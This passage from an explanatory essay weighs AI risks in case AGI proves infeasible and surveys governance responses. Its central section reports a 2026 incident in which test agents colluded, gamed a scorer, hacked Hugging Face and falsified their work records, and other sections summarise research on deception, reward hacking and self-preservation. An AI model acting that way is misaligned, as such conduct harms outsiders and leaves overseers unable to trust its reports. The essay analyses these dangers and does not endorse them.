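| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the intended one only in training | 1 for | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
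| Reward hacking | Scoring well without doing the intended task | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to get something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

No study had good external validity. Only one of the 25 assessments received a "highly" label, and it found evidence against situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible".

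That label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a low probability. If a blurred X-ray seems to show a fracture, a doctor has weak evidence of a broken leg, and she should take a better picture before deciding whether the leg is probably broken. Better evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control may be hard to get, because a fully realistic test might itself be dangerous.

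If loss of control requires all eight properties, evidence against situational awareness is also evidence against loss of control. Uuk and colleagues avoid this problem by not combining the eight judgments into one estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact. The ratings also depend on the raters' strictness. Under stricter standards, only strategic deception remains even weakly plausible, while under more generous ones, both agency and strategic deception become highly plausible.

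The review favoured influential studies, which are more likely to report alarming results, so the evidence may be even weaker than it looks. But its search for studies ended in August 2025, so it covers only models available by the middle of that year. By the time the review was published in October 2026, agents had done something much more serious than anything in the 19 studies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

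In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw, then retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break into through the specified flaw.

OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained private data and gained control of parts of the company's infrastructure.

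The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about the automated scorer they expected to check their work. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

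The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the information would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused.

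The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found successful falsification in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, though every case it noticed was a small and obvious test. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, says in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They usually targeted the scorer. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

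The episode complicates the review's doubts about situational awareness. These agents had detailed ideas about how OpenAI might be testing them, but they were wrong on the most important point. They also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer could have read that too.

METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and had the right to remove non-public information. METR says that, except where noted in its report, it lost nothing important to its conclusions. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The broad outline is probably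 reliable, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, but the motives of individual agents are less certain.

Two other organisations reported incidents that year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Because the reports come from three organisations, it is hard to blame the problem on one company's training methods.

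### Faulty tests or harmful conduct?

Mueller's explanation of the shutdown test can also apply to these incidents. OpenAI gave many agents tasks that they couldn't complete by the permitted method, and METR agrees that this led them to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI also failed to isolate the agents and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. Some agents had enough computing budget to run for days. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. On this view, the incident was an engineering failure, and better tests would prevent another one.

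However, ambiguity explains much less here than in the shutdown test. The agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they discussed this rule at length while trying to get around it. They also described the attack as out of scope before joining it. Clearer wording removed the resistance in DeepMind's experiment, but these agents already understood that nobody wanted what they were doing.

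OpenAI's wording of the rule may have made things worse. OpenAI told agents that they would fail if they used another method, which makes the rule look like part of the scoring. An agent trained to get high scores can respond to this penalty by following the rule or by hiding the violation, and many of these agents tried to hide it.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested a simpler interpretation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. This interpretation explains why the incident was worrying. If a courier company sets impossible delivery times and its drivers start using the pavement, the schedule explains their behaviour, but pedestrians still get hurt. The company should fix the schedule,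 but it should also want drivers who would rather deliver late than drive on the pavement.

Faulty tests help explain why the agents started looking for shortcuts, and the agents' own dispositions help explain why they went on to attack an outside company. If a developer fixed only the tests, an agent might do something similar the next time it was given an impossible task.

### Tests and ordinary use

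In 2025, Mueller wrote that no behaviour of this kind had appeared in production systems, meaning those that customers use. The incidents of 2026 don't refute him, since they came after he wrote and happened during tests. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and called "highly persistent". The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but these agents used it with its hacking filters switched off, which the public could not do.

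His statement is now much less reassuring, though. The agents were being tested, but Hugging Face's servers were in ordinary use by real customers, and an agent that can reach the internet can harm outsiders even during a test. Sol's involvement also shows that a released model can behave this way under some conditions.

Such attacks should be rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. Customers seldom run thousands of agents on the same problem, and they usually have the filters on. The reported incidents also happened in hacking tests, where an agent already assigned to break into one computer departs less from its task by breaking into another than a bookkeeping agent would.

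Customers also give agents impossible tasks. A manager who doesn't know that a receipt is missing might ask an agent to reconcile two sets of accounts. The agent should report the problem, but it could instead invent an entry to make the totals match. This could do damage without any hacking, and it might go unnoticed for months. METR could reconstruct what happened at OpenAI because it had about 1,300 detailed records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Few customers will examine their agents' work so closely, so a lack of reported cases in ordinary use is only modest evidence that there are none.

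### Whose goals were they?

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence of operational autonomy. The agents worked for days without human supervision, set their own intermediate goals, and organized their work in ways no person had asked for. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, took over the research notes of another that had the same task but less budget left. It then gave other agents hundreds of assignments, and some of them delegated parts of the work further. The agents also developed rules for managing shared resources, including a way to veto another agent's plans.

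It is much weaker evidence of self-determination. The agents invented new methods, but most of what they did served a goal OpenAI had given them, which was to get a passing score. They pursued it so far that they attacked a company to learn about a check that didn't exist. An agent that could question its goal might have considered whether a passing score justified the attack.

The best evidence on the other side is that some agents took risks for the group. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, and some deliberately ended their runs so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. One described this kind of help as altruistic. These agents were no longer just maximising their own scores, so the task each had received can't fully explain their behaviour.

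Still, the agents hadn't chosen a new purpose in any strong sense. The group had the same goal each agent started with, to pass the test, and their training to cooperate may explain why they helped. Their sacrifices also count against a survival drive, since an agent that valued its own continued operation would have been unlikely to volunteer. We can learn little about resistance to shutdown from how the attack ended, because many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, apparently when an outside process ended their runs without warning.

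The agent that refused to join came closer to judging its conduct by something other than the score. But its developers had presumably trained it to avoid causing harm, so its refusal doesn't show that it had chosen its own values, and neither does the others' participation. Researchers would have to trace both dispositions through training to find out where they came from, which was outside the scope of METR's investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to do this after serious incidents, and to establish whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

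## Which dangers remain if AGI cannot be built?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a company that had nothing to do with their test, and they didn't need human-level general intelligence or a purpose of their own. A proof that AGI is impossible would remove some larger fears, but it would not prevent another such attack. The table sorts the main dangers by whether they require human-level generality, self-determination or neither.

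| Danger | Does it need human-level generality? | Does it need self-determination? | Can it happen with neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Only across the tasks of AI research | No | Perhaps, in a weaker form |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Yes, and much more | No | Only if extreme ability in a few fields is enough |
| Replacement of nearly all human work | Yes, though many systems could share the work | No | No, but large job losses can |
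| Cyberattack | No | No | Yes |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons and competition between states | No | No | Yes |
| Failures of automated systems | No | No | Yes |
| Surveillance, discrimination and fraud | No | No | Yes |
| Concentration of power | No, though AGI would make it worse | No | Yes |
| Gradual handing over of decisions | No | No | Yes |

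None of these dangers requires self-determination, since even a takeover could come from a machine pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. They would all remain even if Milton Mueller is right that machines can't have goals of their own.

### The dangers that shrink

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, an infinite series of redesigns would take two years in total.

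If people still had to do part of the work, they would slow this down a great deal. Suppose machines did 90 per cent of AI research a thousand times faster, and people did the other 10 per cent at the old pace. Research as a whole would be just under ten times faster, which would be disruptive but not explosive.

The impossibility of AGI would prevent an intelligence explosion only if machines lacked abilities that AI research needs. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the direct path to an intelligence explosion doesn't rely on AGI agents, because AI research consists of tasks that specialised systems could automate. A machine that could never comfort a grieving widow would fall short of AGI, but that gap wouldn't slow the design of chips or training methods.

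Without AGI, machines are less likely to replace nearly all human work, since people would keep the tasks that machines couldn't do, but many jobs could still disappear. If ten people in an office each spend 70 per cent of their time on work that software takes over, three people can do what is left. The firm would need all ten only if it had more than three times as much work as before. Anthony Aguirre, who wants humanity not to build AGI, expects in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* that far fewer jobs would disappear outright without it, but that huge displacement is still probable over a period of years.

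A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so nobody could build one if machines couldn't match people. A machine with extreme ability in a few fields, such as hacking and persuasion, might still be possible. Kasirzadeh notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that some researchers consider such machines a threat to humanity's survival. How serious that threat is depends on how much power those few abilities can bring.

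### Does intelligence bring power?

Mueller accuses believers in AGI of confusing intelligence with omnipotence. In his view, an intelligent machine would still need energy and money to act in the physical world, and rivals would stand in its way.

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, has a more formal version of this argument. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks down a system's ability to affect the world as follows:

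$$\text{Competence} = IKC + KC + C$$

Here $I$ is intelligence, which Luuk defines as skill at picking ideas that turn out to work. $K$ is relevant knowledge, and $C$ is control, the range of actions that a system's permissions, tools and physical access allow. Each lies between 0 and 1. The three terms represent making a discovery, following a known recipe, and using power one already has.

Every term contains $C$, so a system with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is. A highly intelligent system with $I=1$, $K=0.2$ and $C=0.1$ scores 0.14, while a much less intelligent one with $I=0.2$, $K=0.5$ and $C=0.9$ scores 1.44. The formula is a sketch that does not rest on measurements, but Luuk points out that leaders of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state.

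Luuk also argues that intelligence can't replace experiments. Even someone as brilliant as Archimedes couldn't have discovered relativity, because he lacked mathematics and measurements that were developed later. A superintelligence that needed a new physical technology would likewise have to test its ideas, and the tests would take time.

Luuk illustrates this with a simulation in which agents look for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability $\beta$ and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction $r$ of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

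$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

When one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.9 picks a useful one 91 per cent of the time, and an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.1 does so 19 per cent of the time. The cleverer agent is therefore less than five times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of nine, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

Slow tests mattered much more. In the version that represented physical research, each test took 100 times as long as in the digital version. Even an agent that always made the best choice needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

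These results depend on Luuk's assumptions, which the simulation doesn't test. He fixed the length of each test in advance, so greater intelligence could not shorten it. A cleverer scientist might design one experiment that replaces ten, or run many at once. Luuk also accepts that an attack through purely digital systems could be fast.

Mueller's critics emphasise these digital routes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that a superintelligence could make money in financial markets, exploit unknown software flaws and impersonate people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that a rogue AI would need people to do its physical work until dexterous robots were common, but argues that it could persuade, blackmail or pay them. A rogue AI that lacked money might soon be able to steal it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points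 out that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft.

Persuasion is the most doubtful of these methods. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it is often hard to change people's ethical or political beliefs even when they can't think of a counterargument, and people may become more sceptical as AI gets better at arguing. But an agent could pay a courier to deliver a parcel without changing her beliefs.

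Luuk replies that in a well-designed institution, one deceived employee can't hand over anything vital, because important actions need approval from several people through separate channels. This is a good reason to set up such checks, but many institutions lack them.

The physical limits that Mueller cites are also far above what serious harm requires. The world's energy supply may limit how many factories a machine could run, but shutting down a pipeline takes almost no energy, and it doesn't require an army or outcompeting a rival state. In May 2021, criminals used a stolen password to enter the computer network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

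Mueller is right that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and his argument makes a sudden takeover less plausible. But it is much less reassuring about a machine with limited power, or a person who uses one, because limited power is enough to hurt many people.

### Attacks with specialised tools

People carried out the Colonial Pipeline attack, but the Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can now break into a company without human help. Hacking doesn't require the full range of human abilities. It also has the clear criterion of success that Mueller thinks machines need to teach themselves, since a computer can check whether a break-in has worked.

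Specialised scientific models create a similar problem. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for medicines, tested whether its methods could also design highly toxic substances and reported in 2022 that they could. Software of this kind is narrow and couldn't hold a conversation or run a company.

Kasirzadeh takes the exercise as evidence that AI can substantially lower the technical barriers to such weapons. That seems right for the design stage. But the company did not make any of the substances, so the exercise doesn't show that an amateur could turn a design into a weapon.

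Aguirre observes that a rich person with bad intentions could already try to hire a team of chemists, but would have to find experts willing to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. With a capable, more general AI system that obeyed anyone, that person would no longer need willing experts.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Mueller ranks autonomous weapons and competition between states above every other danger from AI. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A weapon can do this with very little intelligence. Even a landmine comes close to meeting the definition, because its victim sets it off.

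The ICRC says autonomous weapons already exist and their users will probably not know exactly whom or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports concern about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though the amount of human oversight varies.

Competition gives armies a reason to take people out of decisions about how to respond to an attack. Suppose an enemy drone will arrive in 20 seconds and an officer needs 60 seconds to approve a response. An army that waits for the officer will respond too late, so it is tempted to let the machine decide, and so is its opponent. Both could end up with weapons that might start a battle by mistake, even if neither wanted that risk.

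Governments have not agreed on binding limits on autonomous weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves two more years to work on a possible accord. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in a UN committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a measure. Khaama Press reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules.

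### Failures, abuse and misplaced trust

Software can also do great damage by accident. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent out a flood of unintended orders and cost the firm about $440 million in 45 minutes. In 2003, a bug in an Ohio power company's alarm software left its operators unaware that their lines were failing. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

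Neither accident involved anything like modern AI. Better software may prevent some failures of this kind, but it also encourages companies to automate more and monitor their systems less. These systems can follow their instructions exactly and still fail, so worries about machines with their own goals don't apply to them.

In other cases, software works as intended and people abuse it. Kasirzadeh cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus, a spyware program, against civil society in Poland. Fraudsters only need software that can imitate a person for a minute or two. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

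Discrimination doesn't require bad intentions. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a program US health systems used to select patients for extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients. The program did its narrow task of predicting future medical costs well, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

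AGI would make it much easier to concentrate power, because its owner could do without most other people's labour. Narrower systems can also reduce the need for labour, though by less. A government that wanted to listen to a million phone lines once needed a huge number of loyal employees, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. Software that transcribes and searches calls can now do most of their work.

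Aguirre doubts that freely available AI models would spread power more widely, as some people hope, because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. His comparison is suggestive, but the case that AI could concentrate power depends more on reasoning than on evidence from AI itself.

People can also lose control by letting machines make more and more decisions. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government used a program known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The program often spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and then lost her job. The program would calculate that she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had correctly claimed benefits. She had to prove that she didn't owe the money. In 2020,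 the government agreed to repay about 721 million dollars.

Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to do on a pocket calculator. The harm came from officials who treated the result as a debt without checking it. More capable systems would make fewer crude mistakes, but people would also have more reason to trust them, and after some years nobody might be left who could do the work without them.

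### Many systems acting together

A collection of AI systems might also do things that no single one could. Drexler expects AI to develop into what he calls comprehensive AI services, a large set of systems that each perform particular tasks. If a hospital needed a new scheduling tool, one service might write the specification, another build the tool and a third test it, with people setting the aims. Some services would develop new services, so the range of tasks could keep growing.

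Drexler thinks this would be safer than a single powerful agent, because each service would have a limited task. But he still sees serious risks. Criminals or governments could use services to do harm, and people could use them to build dangerous agents. Some services could please people while making their lives worse. Services that depend on one another might begin to act like an agent that nobody had designed.

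Drexler's argument works against the view that nobody will build a single general machine, but it doesn't answer the view that no machine can perform certain kinds of task. He says that the "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI, so if some human abilities are beyond all machines, his services can't be fully comprehensive either.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call a related possibility "patchwork AGI". They suggest that general ability could first appear in a network of agents with different skills, none of which is an AGI. Their example is a financial report:

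1. Agent A divides up the job and asks agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and profit from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a report.

The agents can do financial analysis together, but someone who tested each one separately would conclude that none of them could. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not notice immediately if a much larger network became generally capable. Its abilities could grow gradually as agents joined, or suddenly if someone introduced better software for dividing up the work. People would have a financial reason to use such networks, because a cheap specialist is often good enough for a task that doesn't justify an expensive general model.

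The agents in the Hugging Face attack delegated work to one another, but most of them ran on the same model, so they are better evidence that agents can organise themselves than that different specialists can together form a general intelligence. Delegation also can't make up for an ability that every agent lacks. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were poor at judging which research ideas were worth pursuing, and passing that decision to another agent with the same weakness would not improve it.

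On Kasirzadeh's account, AI could pose an existential risk even if no single system or network of systems has general ability. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. She distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse.

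For example, a power grid with 10 per cent spare capacity can lose a station that supplies 5 per cent of its power without a blackout. If earlier problems have cut the spare capacity to 3 per cent, losing the same station could cause one. The event that causes the blackout needn't be any worse than one the grid withstood before.

Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 already badly damaged by disinformation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust what they see or hear can't agree on how to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

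Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. But connections also spread help, such as vaccines, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic. Her example shows how fast a shock can travel, but does not show that the resulting collapse would be permanent.

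Her scenario also assumes very capable AI. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs by 2040, and AI systems handle their own maintenance and even creative development. If AI stopped improving at today's level, the scenario would be much less plausible, but its general mechanism would still work, because it requires only several damaging uses of AI that make one another worse.

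### A different order of priorities

If AGI is infeasible, the priorities change more in order than in number. Research on how to control a machine that outthinks everyone becomes much less urgent, but research on whether agents respect the limits of their tasks remains important because agents well short of AGI have already broken those limits. Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and failures in essential services move towards the top, which is closer to Mueller's own ranking.

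How much it matters whether AGI can be built depends on how someone weighs extinction against lesser harms. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any war has caused. Anyone who ranks dangers by expected deaths may put a takeover by a superintelligence far above everything else, and would have to rethink their ranking if such a takeover turned out to be impossible. People who worry mainly about wrongful debts, blackouts and drone strikes would have to change their priorities much less.

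## What do those who reject AGI want governments to do?

Critics of AGI largely agree that talk of superintelligence helps the companies that sell AI and leads governments to neglect harms that software already causes, but they disagree about the remedy. Milton Mueller wants governments to apply existing law to each use of AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, wants tougher rules for the companies that build it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to prepare society to withstand attacks and accidents.

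These critics also reject AGI to different degrees. Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that the chance of a single system exceeding human cognition in all areas is very close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced, but they consider "superintelligence" incoherent as people usually describe it and AGI useless as a milestone for policy.

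### Regulating each use

Mueller's programme follows from his view, set out in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), that "AI" is not a useful name for what governments are trying to govern. He sees a global system of computing devices, networks, data and software, and denies that it is a new technology with governance problems of its own.

Mueller therefore favours use-based regulation, which attaches rules to an application, such as medical diagnosis or driving. Capability-based regulation instead attaches rules to a model because of what it can do or how much computing power was used to train it, regardless of its use. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, he opposes both licences for the most advanced models and government control of computing power.

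One of his examples is weather control. Suppose a company builds an AI system that decides where aircraft should release silver iodide to make clouds rain. Someone worried about AGI might ask how intelligent the system is and whether it could escape human control. Someone who wants to regulate how AI is used would ask who may alter the weather, over whose land, and who pays if a town floods. Much of this law already exists. Since the 1970s, the United States has required people to report attempts to modify the weather, and aviation authorities regulate the aircraft. A farmer who loses a crop can sue. A treaty in force since 1978 bans hostile uses of environmental modification that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. All these rules apply whether a person, a simple program or a superintelligence plans the flights.

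The cloud-seeding example suits Mueller's case because seeding requires aircraft and chemicals, which regulators already control. An agent that breaks into computers over the internet doesn't need any licensed equipment. Criminal law forbids the break-in, but no agency inspects the agent beforehand.

Regulators have already used the approach Mueller recommends. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that they were applying sector rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. It adds that they designed their tools for such software, so they will need new ones for systems that generate text and images. An official can check a lending program for discrimination by comparing how often it approves applicants from different groups. A chatbot that gives each customer different financial advice in its own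 words is much harder to check, so existing agencies may not be equipped to oversee it even if existing law is adequate.

### Regulating the companies

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes AGI as a vague term that lets technology executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. Hanna and Bender object to the idea that AI will solve social problems that governments have failed to fix. One of their examples is California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could solve homelessness. Software might match people with shelter beds more quickly, but a city with 1,000 homeless people and 600 beds would still be 400 beds short.

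The AI Now Institute similarly objects to the claim that AGI is inevitable. If everyone believes that some company will build AGI regardless of the law, governments have an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use. The belief also protects the largest companies, because if the way to build AGI is to use more data and computing power, investors will favour the few firms that already have plenty of both. AI Now thinks warnings of human extinction have much the same effect as promises of abundance, because both make flawed products look all-powerful.

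Lindsay adds that the companies that would profit from AGI are also asking for safety rules that would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Mueller would treat this as a reason not to license models. AI Now also distrusts the companies, but it wants stricter rules, designed by someone else.

Bender set out some of these rules in March 2023, when she and three colleagues who had written an earlier paper on language models with her responded to a public call for a six-month pause in AI development. They wanted the law to make companies document and disclose their training data, tell people when the text or images they see are synthetic, and answer for their products' output. Later that year, AI Now and two other organisations proposed "zero trust" governance, under which governments would enforce existing laws vigorously, ban some practices, and require companies to show at each stage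 of development that their systems are not harmful.

This approach also includes protecting workers, as in the agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Under that agreement, studios can't require writers to use AI software, and they must disclose if any material they give a writer came from AI.

None of this depends on AGI being impossible. A worker whose employer replaces her with an unreliable chatbot needs the same protection whether or not a better machine is coming. But requiring companies to demonstrate safety in advance is close to the licensing that Mueller rejects, so the two programmes conflict even though their supporters agree about AGI.

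The critics' argument about motives doesn't show that AGI is infeasible, because a company can profit from a true claim, as a drug company does when it says that an effective vaccine works. But the executives' financial interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence about AGI.

### Making society harder to damage

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Electric power had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Similarly, a better AI model has to become a useful product, and people then have to change their habits to use it. In August 2024, about 40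 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

This is why they think AGI is a poor milestone. *At a glance*, AI as Normal Technology's guide to their essays, summarises their view that no level of capability will set off sudden effects. A government that planned to act when AGI arrived would be waiting for an event that nobody could identify with confidence and that might change little immediately.

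The argument is much stronger for jobs than for attacks, because a criminal who wants to shut down a hospital's computers doesn't have to reorganise a workplace first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. For misuse, they rely instead on the claim that society can make new abilities help defenders more than attackers.

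They call this resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Governments could defend against hacking by paying for AI-assisted security tests of schools, hospitals and power grids, and by rewarding people who report flaws in their software. To guard against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These defences work whether an attacker learned the method from an AI model or a textbook.

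Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Its methods include licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, whose numerical settings anyone can download. They object that nonproliferation has a single point of failure. If someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the restrictions no longer work, and a government that relied on them will have no other protection in place.

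Suppose a restriction on models stops 95 per cent of would-be attackers, so that 5 per cent get through if it is the only defence. Three independent defences that each stop 70 per cent let through only 2.7 per cent, because 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. But adding the restriction would cut this to about 0.14 per cent, which seems to favour using all four.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the assumption that the measures are independent. They argue that restricting models weakens the other defences, since it keeps good tools from defenders and limits the access needed for safety work to researchers at a few companies. It also encourages thousands of products to rely on the same few models, so attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them. These harms are plausible for a permanent ban on open models but seem much smaller for a delay of a few months, which defenders could use to repair their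 systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing models before release could help in this way.

They reserve most of their criticism for what they call extraordinary interventions, which they identify by three features:

- The government restricts an activity because of harm it expects, before anyone has shown that the harm occurs.
- The restriction falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
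- The government bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by declaring an emergency.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The US government's attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s had at least the first two. The government argued that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

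The attack on Hugging Face, two months after the essay, is a different case under these criteria because the harm had actually happened and OpenAI was directly responsible for the agents. A law requiring companies to isolate such agents during tests would have none of the three features. Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria therefore allow some rules on developers, even before a product reaches customers.

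Their claim that nonproliferation can't work for long is also open to question. They point out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and say that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, but the specialised chips used for frontier training come close to being one. Their better argument is that rivals and open models follow the leaders within months, so controls on chips delay proliferation only briefly.

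They admit that resilience has a practical weakness. It requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their defences, and the US government is not very good at arranging this. Restricting a handful of AI companies is much simpler. If a legislature rejected restrictions because it thought resilience was better, and then failed to fund resilience, it would have neither.

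They think most of their proposals would help however AI develops. They also want to encourage the open release of models and competition between developers, but they acknowledge that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, if one is feasible. They therefore recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

In a more recent paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure how far it can automate AI research. They criticise both people who think a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. For example, if AI finds promising drugs faster than anyone can test them, they want to know whether trials could become quicker without becoming less safe. They also think it is a mistake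 to resist self-driving cars, because they believe the cars are already safer than human drivers.

Someone can accept all this and still want AI Now's rules. A review in the online legal journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and environmental damage.

### Six traps for research policy

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, including Eryk Salvaggio, are more concerned with what governments and companies choose to research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* identifies six "traps", or ways that aiming at AGI can lead research astray. Some of the co-authors disagree about AGI, and the examples below mostly follow Salvaggio's own view of the traps.

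| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People talk about AGI as if they agreed on what it meant | In one interview, the journalist Ezra Klein and a former White House adviser, Ben Buchanan, used at least five different descriptions |
| Supercharging bad science | With such a vague goal, almost any result can count as progress | Researchers treat fluent writing as proof that a system is becoming generally intelligent |
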